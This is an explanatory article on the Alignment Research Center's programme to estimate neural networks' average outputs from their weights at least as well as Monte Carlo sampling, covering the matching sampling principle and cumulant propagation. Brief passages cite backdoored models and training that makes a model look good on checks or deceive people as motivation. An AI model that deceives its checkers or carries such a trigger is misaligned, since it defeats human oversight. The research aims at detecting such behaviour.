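# Can mechanistic estimators beat Monte Carlo sampling on neural network outputs?

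## Two ways to estimate a network's average output

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a position in a board game, and returns an output. For many purposes, we want to know the average output over all the inputs the network might receive, such as its average error on a task or the share of cases in which it does something forbidden. Machine-learning practitioners nearly always estimate this average by Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and taking the mean of the outputs. A mechanistic estimator is an algorithm that instead works out the average from the weights themselves, without generalising from sampled runs.

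The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine-learning systems with human interests, is betting that mechanistic estimators can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. Safety researchers care because the outputs they fear most may be too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, while a calculation from the network's weights might still estimate their probability.

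### The network and the task

Most of the work so far concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP), about the simplest kind of network there is. It takes a list of n numbers, multiplies it by an n-by-n matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each entry of the result, and repeats. The simple function is usually the ReLU, max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With two hidden layers, the whole network is

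M(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)).

Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of hidden layers, here two. The main ARC paper on the subject, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), uses this form, with no ReLU after the last matrix and no added constants.

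The experimenter specifies the input distribution completely, with each of the n entries drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Given the weight matrices of one particular network, the task is to estimate E[M(X)], its average output over those inputs. The same task covers average loss, since one can usually treat the loss function as a final layer. Needing a formula for the input distribution is a real restriction, but Wu and colleagues point to board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where one could be available.

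Most results also concern random, untrained networks, whose weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. This standard choice of variance keeps the signal roughly the same size however many layers it passes through. A neuron sums n products of a weight and an incoming value, so its squared value is on average n × 2/n = 2 times the mean square of the incoming values. The ReLU then zeroes the negative half of the values, which halves the mean square and cancels the doubling. With variance 1/n, the mean square would halve at every layer.

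### What sampling costs

Suppose that one run of the network on a random input gives an output with mean μ and variance σ². Now average N independent runs. Each run misses μ by a random amount, and the misses are independent, so when one squares their sum the cross terms average to zero. Only the N squared misses survive, worth σ² each. Dividing the sum by N divides its square by N², which leaves a mean squared error (MSE) of

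N·σ² / N² = σ²/N.

This formula does not depend on the dimension of the input, which is the main advantage of sampling. A grid with only two points along each of 256 input directions would require 2²⁵⁶ runs, about 10⁷⁷. Random sampling needs no more runs for 256 directions than for one to reach the same accuracy, provided that σ² is the same.

The weakness of Monte Carlo sampling is that its error shrinks slowly as N grows. Since σ²/N is a squared error, the typical error is σ/√N, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the compute. According to AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, the documentation for a public contest on this task, one run of an MLP with width 256 and depth 8 takes about a million floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications), and reaching 1% accuracy takes roughly 10,000 runs, or about ten billion FLOPs. By the same square-root rule, reaching 0.1%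 would take about a trillion.

*Competing with sampling*, the 2025 post in which the Alignment Research Center set out the research programme, gives an example with the same number of samples. A logic circuit outputs 1 in 49% of cases, although a naive calculation predicts 50%, and about 10,000 samples are enough to detect the gap. For an output that is 0 or 1 about equally often, σ is about one half, so 10,000 samples leave a typical error of 0.005, which is half the gap of 0.01.

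Raw errors are hard to compare between networks whose outputs vary by different amounts, so Wu and colleagues divide the MSE by σ², the variance of a single run. Sampling with N runs has a variance-normalised MSE of exactly 1/N, so any method that scores 0.0001 is as accurate as sampling with 10,000 runs. Theoretical statements tend to fix a tolerance ε instead, the typical error one will accept as a fraction of σ. Sampling then takes about 1/ε² runs.

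### Calculating the average

Wu and colleagues motivate the alternative to sampling by comparing the problem to a one-dimensional definite integral. One can approximate the integral by evaluating the function at random points, but nobody would do so if a closed formula were available.

The simplest example is a network with a single ReLU neuron and one standard normal input z. Its expected output is the integral of z·φ(z) from zero to infinity, where φ is the standard normal density. Since −φ(z) has derivative z·φ(z), the integral is exactly φ(0) = 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for ten thousand random draws of z would instead give an estimate with a typical error of about 0.006.

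The same calculation extends to every neuron in the first hidden layer. Each neuron receives a weighted sum of independent normal inputs, which is itself normal, with a standard deviation s equal to the length of that neuron's row of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The neuron's average output after the ReLU is s/√(2π). Multiplying the list of these averages by the output matrix gives the exact expected output of an MLP with one hidden layer, for any weights, using about as much compute as a single run. Frey and Hinton published analytic formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU on normal inputs in 1999.

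An exact calculation typically becomes intractable from the second hidden layer onward. Neurons in that layer receive weighted sums of ReLU outputs, which are not normally distributed and are generally correlated because every neuron in the first layer receives the same inputs. One can still hope for an approximation that becomes accurate quickly, like the first few terms of a rapidly convergent series.

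### The presumption of independence

Shared inputs cause the same difficulty in a much smaller object. Take three bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the circuit

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

We can estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 by multiplying probabilities gate by gate. Each bracket is 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the estimate for the output is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. Multiplying is valid within each bracket but not between the two, because both contain x₂.

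The estimate is easy to correct once somebody notices the shared input. If the first bracket is 1, then x₂ is 1, so the second bracket depends only on x₃ and is 1 with probability 1/2. That gives 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. We can also get the same answer by keeping the 1/16 and adding the covariance of the two brackets (the average of their product minus the product of their averages), which is also 1/16. The second method is the one that carries over to networks, where the estimators track covariances and their higher-order relatives, the cumulants.

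The gate-by-gate rule and the whole approach come from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). Presuming independence means estimating E[XY] as E[X]·E[Y] by default, when one knows nothing about how the quantities X and Y are related, and revising the estimate when somebody points out a connection. In the paper's own example circuit, the default estimate is 30/64 and the true value is 2/8, so the default can be too high as well as too low.

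Mathematicians have long used this default to reason about primes, and Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with stating it in essentially this form in 2012. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If we presume independence, x and x + 2 are both prime with probability of about 1/(ln N)², which predicts infinitely many such pairs. Correcting for all the known correlations raises the estimated count by only about 30%. The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but that prediction is wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

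A mechanistic estimate can be wrong because it overlooks a correlation, a risk that sampling does not carry. For this reason, the 2022 paper says that seeing a circuit output 1 on a thousand random inputs is more convincing than a heuristic calculation with the same conclusion. But sampling does not explain the result. It would give the same estimate if the circuit were scrambled beyond recognition without changing its outputs, whereas a calculation has to use whatever structure produces them. Calculation also has a practical advantage when the probability is tiny. Distinguishing 2⁻²⁵⁶ from 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling would take around 2²⁵⁶ runs, while for many circuits an argument from structure can do so with exponentially less work.

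Christiano and colleagues originally aimed for a general theory. They defined a "heuristic estimator" as an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. They listed six properties such an algorithm should have, for instance that its estimate of a sum equals the sum of its estimates, but they knew of no algorithm with all six. They deliberately left out one attractive property, that every further argument should improve the estimate, because a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the default guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 moves the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

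*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added to the list the requirement that one should not be able to use an estimator to predict its own errors. Gabriel Wu's Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), applied the idea to networks, with methods that follow the activations (the values of the neurons) through the network across a whole distribution of inputs. *Competing with sampling* then made beating random sampling the explicit goal. That goal is far narrower than a theory of all heuristic reasoning, and one can check whether an algorithm has met it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped to fund the 2026 paper on random MLPs through its Alignment Project.

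### Random inputs, fixed weights

Here, a "random network" has randomly chosen weights that are then held fixed. The algorithm has access to the weights, and only the input varies. Almost all of the large body of work on wide networks with random weights instead holds the input fixed and studies how the output varies over the choice of weights. Statistical physicists call the average over weights "annealed" and the average over inputs with the weights held fixed "quenched."

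For the MLPs described above, the annealed mean is exactly zero for every input and at any width, because each entry of the last matrix is as likely to be positive as negative. For one particular wide random MLP with one hidden layer, however, the formula s/√(2π) implies that each entry of the average output has a typical size of about 0.8, while single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Always estimating zero therefore gives a variance-normalised MSE of about 0.47, roughly the same as averaging two samples. An algorithm has to use the network's actual weights to do much better.

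Wu and colleagues average over weights only to score the method. They estimate the mean output of each random network separately, then average the squared errors over several networks. To compute the errors, they use a Monte Carlo estimate from about 17 billion runs as the true value.

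## The criterion: matching sampling at equal compute

Until 2025, ARC had no standard for deciding when a mechanistic estimate of a mathematical quantity was good enough. Its researchers had tried to define a good explanation directly, such as by how many bits of surprise it removes. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) recalled that it was always confusing why any particular formal requirement was necessary. The matching sampling principle (MSP) replaced those requirements with the criterion that an explanation of a network is good enough if an algorithm given the explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as Monte Carlo sampling with the same compute. ARC conjectures that every network has such an explanation.

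The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects the explanation to be a formal object, possibly as large and unreadable as the network itself, so people need not be able to follow it. Nearly all other work on interpreting neural networks aims at a partial understanding in human terms. The change of goal also made the daily work more concrete. A physicist who spent two weeks at ARC in late 2025 wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that its earlier ideas had been hard to translate into experiments, but the researchers now argued at a whiteboard over combinatorics problems.

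### The principle, clause by clause

Write M for an architecture (the network's wiring before anyone fills in the weights), θ for the weights and M_θ for the resulting network. In ARC's statement the input x is a string of n random bits and the output is a number. Realistic inputs can still fit this form, because one can put a generator in front of the network that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals. The explanation, or advice, is π. The estimator G_M takes the weights, the advice and a tolerance ε. The first version of the principle then reads:

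For every architecture M there exists an estimator G_M such that, for all weights θ, there exists advice π of length at most O(|θ|) such that, for every tolerance ε > 0, G_M(θ, π, ε)

- runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²),
- satisfies (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)], and
- is mechanistic.

The order of the phrases matters. The estimator comes before the weights, so a single algorithm has to work for every network with that architecture. The advice comes after the weights but before the tolerance, so it can describe a particular network, but the same advice has to work for both rough and precise estimates.

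Advice of length O(|θ|) is at most a fixed multiple of the size of the weights. ARC wants advice this short because it hopes to learn the advice alongside the weights, with updates that take no longer than updates to the network. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain far more structure than its size.

The limits on time and error match those of sampling with 1/ε² runs up to a constant factor, which the O hides here too. An estimator that took five times as long as sampling at every tolerance would still satisfy the principle, but it would have a larger error than sampling in an experiment at equal compute.

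The principle would be trivial without the word "mechanistic", because sampling itself meets the limits on time and error, at least on average over its random draws.

### Advice that states the answer

The first version has a loophole. The advice can include the value of E[M_θ(x)], which takes very little space, and the estimator can return it without anyone having to understand the network.

ARC's repair is to split the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The advice has to be settled before anyone draws c at random. The estimator then receives c and estimates the average over x alone, and its error only has to be small on average over contexts:

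E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

A context of 100 bits gives 2¹⁰⁰ different averages to estimate, about 10³⁰, which is too many to list in advice proportional to the size of any real network. With a context of only ten bits, a table of all 1,024 answers might still fit, so the principle matters only when contexts are long. The idea behind the repair is that an algorithm with a full account of the network's structure should be able to answer all sorts of questions about it as well as sampling can, provided that nobody picks the questions to defeat it.

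This proviso is why the error is averaged over c. An architecture can be built to run c as a computer program on x. Since the advice cannot depend on c, requiring accuracy for every c would mean handling even the worst-case program without advice specific to it, which ARC considers too much to ask.

Most of the experiments use random networks, a special case of this version in which θ is empty and c consists of the randomly drawn weight matrices. No advice is needed because there is no θ for it to describe. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) states this case separately in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), as the claim that for any architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator at least matches sampling over random instances of the architecture. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats several other problems the same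 way, including the probability that a random point satisfies many random linear inequalities at once. Success on problems like these supports the average-case principle but does not test the claim about advice.

### Advice that someone can find

The repaired principle is still only a claim that good advice exists. For a trained network, this is useful only if we can also find the advice with a feasible amount of compute. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a second formulation, which it calls "train and explain".

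Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed covers all the randomness of training, including the initial weights and the choice of data at each step. The conjecture is that for every such T there exists an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice E(s), in time at most O(Time(T)). The estimator has the same time limit as before, and its error now has to be small on average over seeds as well as contexts:

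E_{c,s}[(G_M(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

Since E has the seed, it can follow training step by step and build the explanation as the structure forms in the weights. The existence version is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited compute, so T can search for the worst possible weights and E can search for the most helpful advice.

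If explaining a network takes as much compute as training it, the total compute doubles. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. But the hidden constant factor could make the tax several times higher, and a company racing its competitors might well refuse to accept that.

Hilton uses the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, to explain why it helps to watch training instead of studying the finished weights. There may be no efficient way to tell from the weights whether a network contains a backdoor. Given advice that points to the backdoor, estimating how often it fires could be much easier.

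### What "mechanistic" means

Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the advice contains nothing else. The estimator runs the network on a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would return 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ, because it can count the hundred inputs it has checked but has no structural reason to infer anything about the others from them.

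With n = 100, the mechanistic estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, which is absurd if the network always outputs 1. The Alignment Research Center accepts this consequence. It believes that a network which always outputs 1 has a short explanation for doing so, and that the estimator may return 1 only after receiving that explanation as advice. Without the advice, the estimator does much worse than sampling on this example.

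In a second example, the mechanistic estimator gives the better answer. Winer considers the function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and asks for its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 540 values of +1 and 460 of −1. Sampling divides the total of 80 by 1,000 and returns 0.08. The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values at different numbers are unrelated. It divides the same total by 2³⁰ and returns about 0.00000007. Mathematicians have proved that the two signs balance in the long run, but not that the values are unrelated. ARC holds that if the presumption is wrong, some further argument would explain why, and one could give that argument to the estimator as advice.

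Winer lets the estimator choose the thousand numbers at random, so randomness itself is allowed. ARC's usual working rule is that the estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons move together on 100 inputs, the estimator may not treat them as correlated in general, even if it drew those inputs from a distribution it had derived from the weights.

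The criterion is strict because training may have optimised a model to look good on whatever people check, and possibly to deceive them. Winer describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that are too simple to be dangerous and cannot work together to cause harm. Examining one neuron at a time would not achieve this, because deception would arise from how the neurons interact.

ARC acknowledges that none of this amounts to a definition. Hilton reports that its researchers now meet few borderline cases and can usually agree on whether an algorithm counts as mechanistic, but cannot yet write down a test for outsiders to apply. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a note on ARC's programme, describes "mechanistic" as "feels pretty different from sampling" and proposes judging borderline methods by whether they help with the tasks ARC cares about. Whether an algorithm avoids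 random and pseudorandom sampling is only a rough test. It would exclude Winer's use of randomly chosen numbers and admit cubature, which averages the outputs on a fixed set of well-chosen inputs and arguably still generalises from them to the rest.

Nobody can prove or refute the principle in full generality while "mechanistic" has no definition. Researchers can still measure time and error exactly for a particular class of networks, and then argue only about whether the winning algorithm is mechanistic.

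### Why ARC asks only for a match

Suppose the earlier logic circuit, which outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, has 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output. Those ten bits can form 1,024 patterns, and the circuit just happens to output 1 on 49% of them.

Good advice for this circuit is that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The advice does not include the 49%, because there is no structural reason for that number. The estimator has to compute it by running the circuit on all 1,024 patterns. This gives an exact answer with about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs to tell 49% from 50%.

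Now suppose that there is time for only k runs, with k below 1,024. The estimator checks k patterns and counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. If the outputs behave like coin flips, each unchecked pattern adds a variance of 1/4 to the total, so the MSE is (1,024 − k)/(4 × 1,024²). The MSE of sampling is 1/(4k). Taking square roots gives the typical errors:

| Runs | Sampling | Mechanistic estimator |
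|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

The advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where the typical error of sampling is only twice the estimator's. The Alignment Research Center expects many networks to have a range of tolerances like this, in which the estimator has time to check much, but not all, of the randomness in the network. Within that range even a perfect explanation helps only a little, so the most that can be guaranteed for all weights and tolerances is that the estimator matches sampling.

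Using structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for an estimate. Suppose a program inspects a model's outputs for catastrophes and raises the alarm only when three independent conditions all hold. If each condition holds one time in a million, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. If we know about the three conditions, we can estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

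Because trained networks have a great deal of structure, ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator that at least matches sampling on all networks would beat it by a wide margin on trained ones, except perhaps at very small tolerances. ARC has not proved this, and an estimator could meet the limits on time and error without beating sampling by much on any network.

### Which sampling method to match

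A reader of ARC's post objected that its baseline is only "simple Monte Carlo", and that many sampling methods are better. Importance sampling, for example, draws more inputs from the region where the rare event is likely, then weights the results to undo the bias. The reader added that understanding the network could help someone choose that region. On this view, the benefit comes from using structure, whether or not one also samples.

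ARC's example supports this. The shortcut with the three conditions still estimates each condition by sampling. All of the gain comes from knowing that there are three conditions and that they are independent.

ARC replied that a mechanistic estimator should be able to beat every sampling method. Clever sampling methods get their advantage from structure in the function, and a mechanistic estimator can use the same structure. ARC also argued that this stronger claim almost follows from the principle.

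The argument uses a version of the principle without ε. Given a network M_θ, let M′_θ be a larger network that takes m inputs, runs M_θ on each and outputs the mean. M′_θ has the same average output as M_θ, takes m times as long to run, and has 1/m of the variance. Matching one run of M′_θ is therefore the same as matching m samples of M_θ, so the principle can be stated for ε = 1 alone.

M′_θ can use any unbiased sampling method in place of the plain mean, with the method's random numbers as its input. The variance of M′_θ is then the squared error of that method. If the principle holds for M′_θ, some mechanistic estimator has an error at least as small in about the same time. ARC says "almost follows" because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture. The argument could therefore produce a new estimator for every sampling method and every m, but ideally a single estimator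 would beat them all.

This makes the principle easier to refute, because each good sampling method is another that some mechanistic estimator has to match, but it doesn't make the principle more likely to be true. Hilton agrees that the strongest forms of the conjecture have to outperform all of these methods, including importance sampling.

The evidence so far is mixed. On random MLPs of width 256, Wu and colleagues also tested quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than independent draws. It improved on simple Monte Carlo by a factor of about 1 to 10, much less than the best of their own algorithms did on the shallower networks. On small trained language models, importance sampling beat ARC's best method based on the models' internals. Hilton says that ARC has not demonstrated the principle for realistic transformers.

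### Randomness and ignorance

The intuition behind the principle is older than ARC. In *Worse Than Random*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a lock with four steps and 20 numbers to choose from at each, which makes 160,000 combinations. Entering 0-0-0-0 over and over will probably never open it. Entering random combinations works better. The improvement comes from knowing that a combination that has failed once will fail again, not from the randomness itself, and trying the combinations in order makes better use of that knowledge. A systematic search takes about 80,000 tries on average, compared with 160,000 for random guessing.

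Yudkowsky's general rule is that if you know enough to see that a fixed procedure is foolish, you know enough to design a better one. The Alignment Research Center quotes this rule to support its view that if an estimator does worse than sampling after receiving advice, the advice must have omitted some of the structure.

Yudkowsky names two exceptions to the rule. One is that using everything you know can take more computation than it saves. This matters for the MSP because it is a claim about equal compute. A network may have structure that explains its average output, but exploiting that structure may take so much computation that running the network on random inputs is a better use of the time. In effect, the MSP is a conjecture that this never happens once the advice is available.

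The other exception is an adversary. Suppose an estimator always checks the same thousand inputs. Anyone who knows the list can choose weights that make the network behave well on those inputs and badly everywhere else. Choosing the inputs at random prevents this. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that the conventional view in machine learning is that randomised algorithms sometimes do better and that this isn't strange. A commenter on MinibearRex's repost of the essay, *Seq Rerun Worse Than Random* (2012), pointed out that for some problems a known randomised algorithm provably beats every deterministic one.

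The MSP gives the adversary this advantage, because the weights are chosen after the estimator. The advice removes it, because the advice is chosen after the weights and can describe what the adversary did. An estimator may also pick its inputs at random, as Winer allows, but it must not generalise from them. Yudkowsky argues against relying on chance, while ARC's rule forbids unexplained generalisation, so one could accept all of *Worse Than Random* and still doubt the MSP.

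### Advice that nobody can check

The principle does not require the estimator to verify its advice. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for this leniency. First, in the train-and-explain version, the accuracy guarantee already covers the whole process, since the error must be small on average over training seeds whether or not anyone can check the advice. Second, some important facts about a network have no short proof. For example, a training algorithm might try a vast number of candidate weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm has access to the training run, so it can report how the weights were chosen, but it cannot give a structural reason for the high average because none exists.

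One could instead require advice that the estimator can verify, but ARC would then allow the estimator |θ| times as much time. To see where this factor comes from, suppose that each setting of the weights gives a completely random function from 40 input bits to +1 or −1. There are about 10¹² inputs, so the average output of a typical function differs from 0 by about 10⁻⁶. If the weights take up a million bits, an adversary can choose from 2^1,000,000 functions, and the most extreme one has an average about a thousand times further from 0, or about 0.001.

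An estimator that uses only the fact that the function is random will output 0, with an error of 0.001. Sampling reaches the same accuracy after a million runs and then keeps improving. The estimator cannot match sampling again until it has time to check nearly all 10¹² inputs, a million times as much compute. That factor of a million is the number of bits in the weights. ARC prefers unverifiable advice partly because it does not expect anyone to be able to supply that factor of extra compute in practice.

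Unverifiable advice may make the principle too easy to satisfy, depending on what else the advice can contain. The random context rules out a list of answers, but not obviously a second neural network trained on sampled outputs to predict the average for each context. This network could be as small as the original and take no longer to train, and the estimator would only have to run it. It would probably fail at small tolerances, where the required accuracy keeps rising. At loose tolerances, the only objection is that it learned by generalising from samples. The formal definition doesn't exclude it on those grounds, because ARC applies the word "mechanistic" to the estimator and not to the algorithm that writes the advice. The second network is excluded only by an informal understanding that advice should describe a network's structure, plus any oddities that the training process selected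 for.

### How far the conjecture reaches

The principle is meant to hold for every architecture, including one that can run any computer program. If M is a universal computer that treats θ as a program and stops it after a million steps, the MSP implies that a single estimator can estimate the average output of any such program as well as sampling can, given advice no longer than a fixed multiple of the program's length. ARC points out that this case would imply all the others, because any network can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its weights.

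An even stranger variant, which ARC calls "arguably bold," uses random programs and gives the estimator no advice. The estimator's average error over programs must shrink to zero as its time budget grows, so its error on each program must too. Without advice, the estimator would probably have to search systematically for the programs' structure.

Wu and colleagues restate the conjecture even more broadly, proposing that a mechanistic procedure can match or exceed any estimation procedure if it is given the training history, or the selection process, behind any weights involved. They reason that checking things blindly should never be better than deliberately choosing what to check.

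They also give chess as an example. People usually estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by having them play many games and counting the wins. If the conjecture is right, one could estimate the win rate equally well without playing any games, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies. Wu and colleagues describe their algorithms as a first glimpse of how this might be possible, but those algorithms have good guarantees only for networks with random weights, which have no learned strategies to reason about.

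## How cumulant propagation works

Cumulant propagation estimates a network's average output by calculating a statistical summary of the neurons' values at each layer, without running the network on any input. The first summary consists of the means and covariances of the inputs, which the experimenter specifies. The algorithm then calculates a new summary from the previous one at each weight matrix and each ReLU, and returns the means after the last matrix.

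The method relies on the network being wide. Each neuron then receives a weighted sum of many values, and such a sum tends towards a Gaussian distribution when the values are only weakly related. Means and covariances fully determine a joint Gaussian distribution, but the neurons' inputs are only close to Gaussian, so the algorithm describes the difference with higher-order cumulants.

### What cumulants measure

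A joint cumulant κ(X₁, …, X_k) measures how k quantities vary together, beyond what smaller groups of them can account for. The definition is the partition formula, which writes the average of a product as a sum over all the ways to split its factors into groups:

E[X₁⋯X_k] = Σ over partitions π of {1, …, k} of Π over groups S in π of κ(X_i : i in S).

With one quantity, this gives κ(X) = E[X], the mean. With two, it gives E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y), so κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Three quantities have five partitions:

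E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

We already know every term on the right except the first, so the equation defines the third-order cumulant. For example, let X and Y be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z = XY. All three means are zero. Any two of the variables are independent, so the covariances are also zero. But XYZ is always 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1, which reflects a dependence among the three variables that doesn't appear in the covariances.

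The same quantity can appear more than once. κ(X, X) is the variance of X, and for a quantity with mean zero the fourth cumulant is

κ(X, X, X, X) = E[X⁴] − 3·Var[X]²,

where the 3 counts the ways to split four factors into two pairs. A normal distribution with mean zero has E[X⁴] = 3·Var[X]², so its fourth cumulant is zero. In fact, all cumulants of a Gaussian from the third order on are zero. Joint cumulants are also zero whenever the quantities in them split into two independent groups. Leaving a cumulant at zero is therefore a way of presuming independence, and including it is a way of correcting that presumption.

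### Through a weight matrix

Multiplying by a weight matrix is the easy step, because cumulants are linear in each of their arguments. If the neurons h have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z = Wh has means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. The third-order cumulants follow the same pattern:

κ(z_i, z_j, z_k) = Σ over a, b, c of W_ia · W_jb · W_kc · κ(h_a, h_b, h_c).

This step is exact, but it takes most of the compute. A layer with 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones (fewer if we count each set of neurons only once). Evaluating the triple sum separately for every entry would take about n⁶ operations. Applying the matrix to one index at a time reduces this to about n⁴, or n^(K+1) for cumulants of order K. Since one run of the network takes about n² operations per layer, basic cumulant propagation up to order K takes about as much compute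 as n^(K−1) runs.

### Through a ReLU

If a neuron's input z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output after the ReLU is

E[ReLU(z)] = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. When μ = 0, this reduces to σ/√(2π), the formula for the first hidden layer. The variance of the output has a similar formula.

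We also need to know how the outputs of different neurons vary together. It helps to replace the ReLU with a polynomial, since the partition formula can then turn averages of products into cumulants. A Taylor series would fail because the ReLU has a corner at zero. The algorithm uses a Hermite expansion instead, which gives the polynomial of each degree with the smallest mean squared error over the neuron's Gaussian inputs. For a standard normal input, it builds this polynomial from the Hermite polynomials

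He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, …,

any two of which have an average product of zero. The expansion is

ReLU(z) = a₀ + a₁·He₁(z) + (a₂/2!)·He₂(z) + (a₃/3!)·He₃(z) + …, where a_k = E[ReLU(z)·He_k(z)].

The first five coefficients are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399. Stopping at degree two gives the approximation 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1), which is 0.90 instead of 1 at z = 1, and −0.10 instead of 0 at z = −1. The approximation is far off at z = −3, but such inputs are rare. Its mean squared error is 0.011, compared with a variance of 0.341 for the ReLU's output.

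For a neuron with a different mean and variance, the polynomials use (z − μ)/σ and the coefficients change. One can also calculate a_k by averaging the k-th derivative of the ReLU over the neuron's inputs. The first derivative is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so a₁ is the probability that the neuron is active.

When the inputs are jointly Gaussian, the covariance between two outputs is

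Cov[ReLU(z_i), ReLU(z_j)] = Σ over k ≥ 1 of (1/k!) · a_k(i) · a_k(j) · Cov[z_i, z_j]^k.

The first term multiplies the covariance of the inputs by the probability that each neuron is active. If the covariance is small, its higher powers are much smaller, so one or two terms are enough.

Wu and colleagues extend this to cumulants of any order and to inputs that are not Gaussian. Their formula picks a Hermite term for each neuron involved and draws as many dots for that neuron as the degree of the term. It then sums over the ways of grouping the dots that connect all of the neurons. Each group contributes the joint cumulant of its neurons' inputs. The sum leaves out groups of one or two dots that belong to a single neuron, since the Hermite coefficients already account for each neuron's mean and variance. The diagrams are essentially the cluster expansions of statistical physics, with larger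 groups as well as pairs. For the mean of a single neuron, the formula starts

E[ReLU(z)] = a₀ + (a₃/3!)·κ₃ + (a₄/4!)·κ₄ + …,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of z. The Gaussian estimate is a₀, and the other terms correct it.

### A network small enough to check

Take two independent standard normal inputs x₁ and x₂, and let

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Both z₁ and z₂ are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.6. Let h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂), let u = h₁ − h₂, and let the network's output be ReLU(u).

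The simplest estimate replaces the input to each step with its mean. Both h₁ and h₂ have a mean of 0.399, so u has a mean of 0, and the estimate is ReLU(0) = 0. This is too low, because the output is never negative and is sometimes positive.

A better estimate includes the variances. Each h has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341. If we treat h₁ and h₂ as independent, u has a variance of 0.682 and a standard deviation of 0.826. Treating u as normal then gives an average output of 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329.

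Covariance propagation also uses the covariance of h₁ and h₂. The first term of the series is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.150, the second is ½ × 0.399² × 0.6² = 0.029, and the rest add about 0.001, so the covariance is about 0.180. The variance of u is therefore 2 × (0.341 − 0.180) = 0.322. Its standard deviation is 0.568, and the estimate becomes 0.568 × 0.399 = 0.227.

In this case we can also compute the average output exactly. Since ReLU(h₁ − h₂) = max(h₁, h₂) − h₂, it equals E[max(z₁, z₂, 0)] − E[max(z₂, 0)]. The average maximum of three mean-zero, jointly Gaussian variables is the sum of the standard deviations of their pairwise differences, divided by 2√(2π). Here those standard deviations are √0.8, 1 and 1, so the average maximum is 0.577. Subtracting E[max(z₂, 0)], which is 0.399, gives 0.178.

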